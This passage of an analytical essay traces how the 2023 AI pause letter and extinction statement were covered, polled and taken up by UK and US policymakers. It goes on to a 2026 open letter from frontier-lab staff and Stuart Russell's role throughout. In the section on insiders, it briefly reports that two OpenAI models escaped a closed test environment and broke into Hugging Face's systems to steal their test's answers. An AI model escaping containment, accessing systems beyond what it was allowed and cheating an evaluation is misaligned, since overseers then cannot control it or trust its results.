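Coverage of the extinction statement had a different emphasis. The *New York Times* used "industry leaders" in its headline, the *Washington Post* "tech leaders", The Verge "top AI researchers and CEOs", and Ars Technica "OpenAI execs". Of these five outlets, only TechCrunch named an individual in its headline, and it named Altman.

The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* contrasted the two lists of signatories. Musk and other well-known technology leaders had signed the March letter, but few people from the leading AI laboratories had. The news in May was that the heads of those laboratories were now warning about their own work. Russell's signature was not news, because he had been giving the same warning for nine years.

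### Which text needed him more

Russell may have mattered more to the pause letter than to the extinction statement, because the statement had so many other eminent signatories. One way to test this is to imagine each list without him.

The extinction statement would have lost very little without Russell's signature. It would still have had those of Hinton, Bengio, the heads of three leading companies, and Norvig, Russell's co-author on their AI textbook.

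Musk's involvement was a bigger problem for the pause letter, and one that Russell's signature could help solve. On the first day, Bloomberg reported that Musk had been looking into starting a rival to OpenAI and that his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's biggest contributor. The BBC mentioned that he was an adviser to the institute. Readers who distrusted the letter for these reasons might have been reassured by an eminent scientist with no AI company of his own. Bengio and Russell were the two such scientists reporters named most often. Without Russell, the letter would have depended heavily on Bengio for that reassurance.

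So the idea is probably right, but this test shows only how easily the organisers could have replaced Russell, not how many people he persuaded. In March most readers saw Musk's name first, and many never saw his. Russell's signature probably counted for more with other researchers, who knew who he was. Ricardo Baeza-Yates told the MIT students that the main signatories gave the letter its potential impact, though he did not single out Russell.

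Russell also spent the following weeks explaining the letter to newspapers, broadcasters and podcasters, which may have helped it more than his signature did. But he was already a well-known speaker on AI, and journalists would surely have called him about GPT-4 even if he had not signed.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters began asking Americans about the pause within days. On 3 April YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on global problems, asked about a pause in more neutral terms. In June it showed people the extinction statement and asked whether they agreed.

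| Poll of US adults, 2023 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (several wordings) | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Support or oppose a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May | Whether AI poses a risk to humanity's future | 61% agree, 22% disagree |
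| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | Agree or disagree with the extinction statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |

Both texts were therefore popular, at least with people who had just heard them described. The polls don't show that either text changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the same people the same questions beforehand. The Reuters/Ipsos poll can't show an effect of the extinction statement, since its fieldwork ended two weeks before the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety cited the poll's 61% figure in its press release as evidence of "growing public sentiment", which describes public opinion before the statement's release.

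Support for a pause was seven to ten points higher in YouGov's poll than in Rethink Priorities'. The mention of 1,000 technology leaders may have caused some of that difference, but the two organisations also used different samples and wordings.

The Pew Research Center provides a better comparison over time because it repeats its questions. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. Both texts came out during those eight months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. Some people may also have become more worried after seeing a fake photograph or hearing that their employer planned to use AI. Pew's figures cannot separate these possible causes. The share was still about half in 2025.

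None of these polls isolates the effect of Russell's signature. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same letter to two randomly chosen groups, with his name on only one copy, and compare the groups' opinions. The effect of one name among many would probably be small, so they would need a lot of people. Suppose support for a pause is about 50% and his name raises it by two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, they would need about

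2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800 people in each group,

or nearly 20,000 in total. That is about eight times the size of either Rethink Priorities poll.

### What endorsements do to opinion

In their AI experiments, Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of news about existential risk rather than the effect of experts' names. The better evidence on the influence of experts themselves comes from research on topics other than AI.

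The most encouraging result for the organisers of the two texts is from the Czech Republic. In 2021, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that about 90% of Czech doctors trusted the approved Covid-19 vaccines, while the public thought only about half did. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the true figure. Over the following nine months, vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher than among people who had not been told. The result is impressive because the researchers measured people's behaviour as well as their stated views.

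The extinction statement seems designed to correct a similar mistake about how many experts worry about extreme risks. But Bartoš and colleagues could give people a percentage for the whole profession, which can't be worked out from a list of signatories. AI researchers were also much more divided about extinction than Czech doctors were about vaccines, so an accurate percentage would have been less persuasive.

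Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The messages corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and slightly increased belief and worry, but did not increase support for public action. If AI is similar, a list of scientists who signed could help persuade people that the risk of extinction is real, as the extinction statement implies, without persuading them to support the pause that the letter called for.

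Scientists can also lose trust by taking sides. In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) showed some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Donald Trump's supporters then trusted *Nature* much less, including on Covid-19, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. In 2023, AI was a much less partisan subject than a presidential election, so Russell probably lost little trust by signing. But the result is a reason for scientists to be careful about signing alongside a celebrity as divisive as Musk.

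### Britain

The British government published its plans for regulating AI on the day the pause letter came out. According to a Reuters story carried by KSL, ministers planned to leave AI to the bodies that already regulated competition, human rights, and health and safety, and not to set up a new one. The letter's signatories, by contrast, were asking for "new and capable regulatory authorities".

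The government's tone changed quickly. When the extinction statement appeared, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In June he announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. On 26 October he quoted the whole statement in a speech, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts without naming Russell. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

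Sunak's speech is the best evidence that either text reached a head of government. It shows that the statement was useful to him, but not that it changed his policy. His government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. The statement may have made it easier for Sunak to give time to a subject he already cared about.

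The prime minister also had an obvious reason to quote this text and not the pause letter. He could agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority and act on that by holding a conference, whereas endorsing the letter would have meant asking companies he was courting to stop work.

### The United States

The White House's response to the statement was milder. When reporters asked about it, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that people had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities. Vice-President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May.

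President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to notify the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. These requirements were close to the tracking of large systems that the pause letter's signatories had asked for, but the order did not require any company to pause training. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

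Russell had his most direct influence in Congress. On 25 July 2023, he, Bengio and Amodei testified at a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", held by a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. All three witnesses had signed the extinction statement, but Amodei had not signed the pause letter. In the opening lines of his written testimony, Russell based his authority on more than 40 years in the field and did not mention his textbook. He also praised the subcommittee's bipartisan approach.

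All three witnesses had signed the statement, but that does not show that it led to the hearing. The same subcommittee had heard from Altman on 16 May, two weeks before the statement was published, and a senator looking for an AI company head and two eminent scientists in the summer of 2023 might well have chosen these three men anyway. The signatures did give the witnesses a common position. Although they disagreed about a pause, all three could tell the senators that they had signed the same sentence.

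In September, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that developed advanced models such as GPT-4. Russell had recommended licensing in July, but Altman had already done so in May, and the senators had reasons to listen to both. Their proposal did not become law.

### From professors to insiders

In March 2023 the pause letter had almost no support inside the leading laboratories. Perrigo reported that no OpenAI employee had signed at launch and counted at least four signatories from Google, three of them at DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures on launch day, including 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 533 from Anthropic. Of the total, 267 were anonymous. In a blog post, Willison (2026) reported that the letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

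The news coverage had also changed. Stan (2026) called the signatories "AI insiders" in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Euronews ran the headline *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026). Neither headline mentioned a celebrity or a professor, because the coverage focused on the signatories' jobs.

The insiders also had new evidence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described how two OpenAI models had recently escaped from a closed test environment and then broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

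In their open letter, the frontier lab employees asked only for tools to slow AI development, less than the signatories of the pause letter had wanted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the employees who signed, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, published in his newsletter thezvi, that the organisers had gained support by leaving the nature of the danger vague. The Center for AI Safety had gained support in much the same way in 2023 by keeping its statement short. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the result was "softpedaling", and compared it to engineers promoting a bridge that might well collapse.

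The number of signatures was large for an industry with such bitter rivalries, but small next to the companies' workforces. Mowshowitz reproduced these figures from the evening of the launch:

| Company | Signatures | Employees, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so the 10,219 can cover only a small part of the company. The signatories included people from other parts, such as Google Cloud. But support for the letter was much stronger among senior people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Many employees who did not sign may never have seen the letter or may have worked in sales.

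Signing also took less courage at OpenAI and Anthropic than it might seem, since both companies endorsed the letter. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, rejected the suspicion that the signatories wanted to hype their products or capture the regulators, writing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the insiders meant what they said. His testimony about his colleagues is reasonable, but he could not vouch for more than 1,000 people.

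The professors and the insiders are not entirely separate groups. The Center for AI Safety described Dawn Song in 2023 as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy, and she signed in 2026 as a vice-president at Meta. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, had been one of the lead researchers at Russell's centre. Several other signatories had done doctoral research there, including Rohin Shah of Google and Micah Carroll and Sam Toyer of OpenAI. Russell's teaching may therefore explain some of his agreement with the insiders.

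The letter supports Russell's claim, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, that company heads wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone. Five months later, Amodei and senior staff at the other companies signed a text saying that competition discouraged any company from slowing down by itself. They did not call for disarmament, but the public no longer had to rely on Russell's account of private conversations.

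By September, insiders were starting the public argument and famous scientists were backing them. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the staff letter, resigned from Anthropic, partly because, he said, the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading figures in the field had supported him. A few days later, a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

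In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws responded directly to the laboratories, calling on them to agree immediately on a way to pace their work. They said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. This demand was much closer to that of the 2023 pause letter than anything the staff had asked for.

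Journalists continued to cite Russell and to describe him in different ways. A PC Gamer headline had recently mentioned the textbook. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) called him a "top computer science researcher". In November, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) called him an "AI pioneer" and reported his warning that freely downloadable models might within a year be powerful enough to help people make biological weapons. He proposed building chips with a security lock that nobody could remove.
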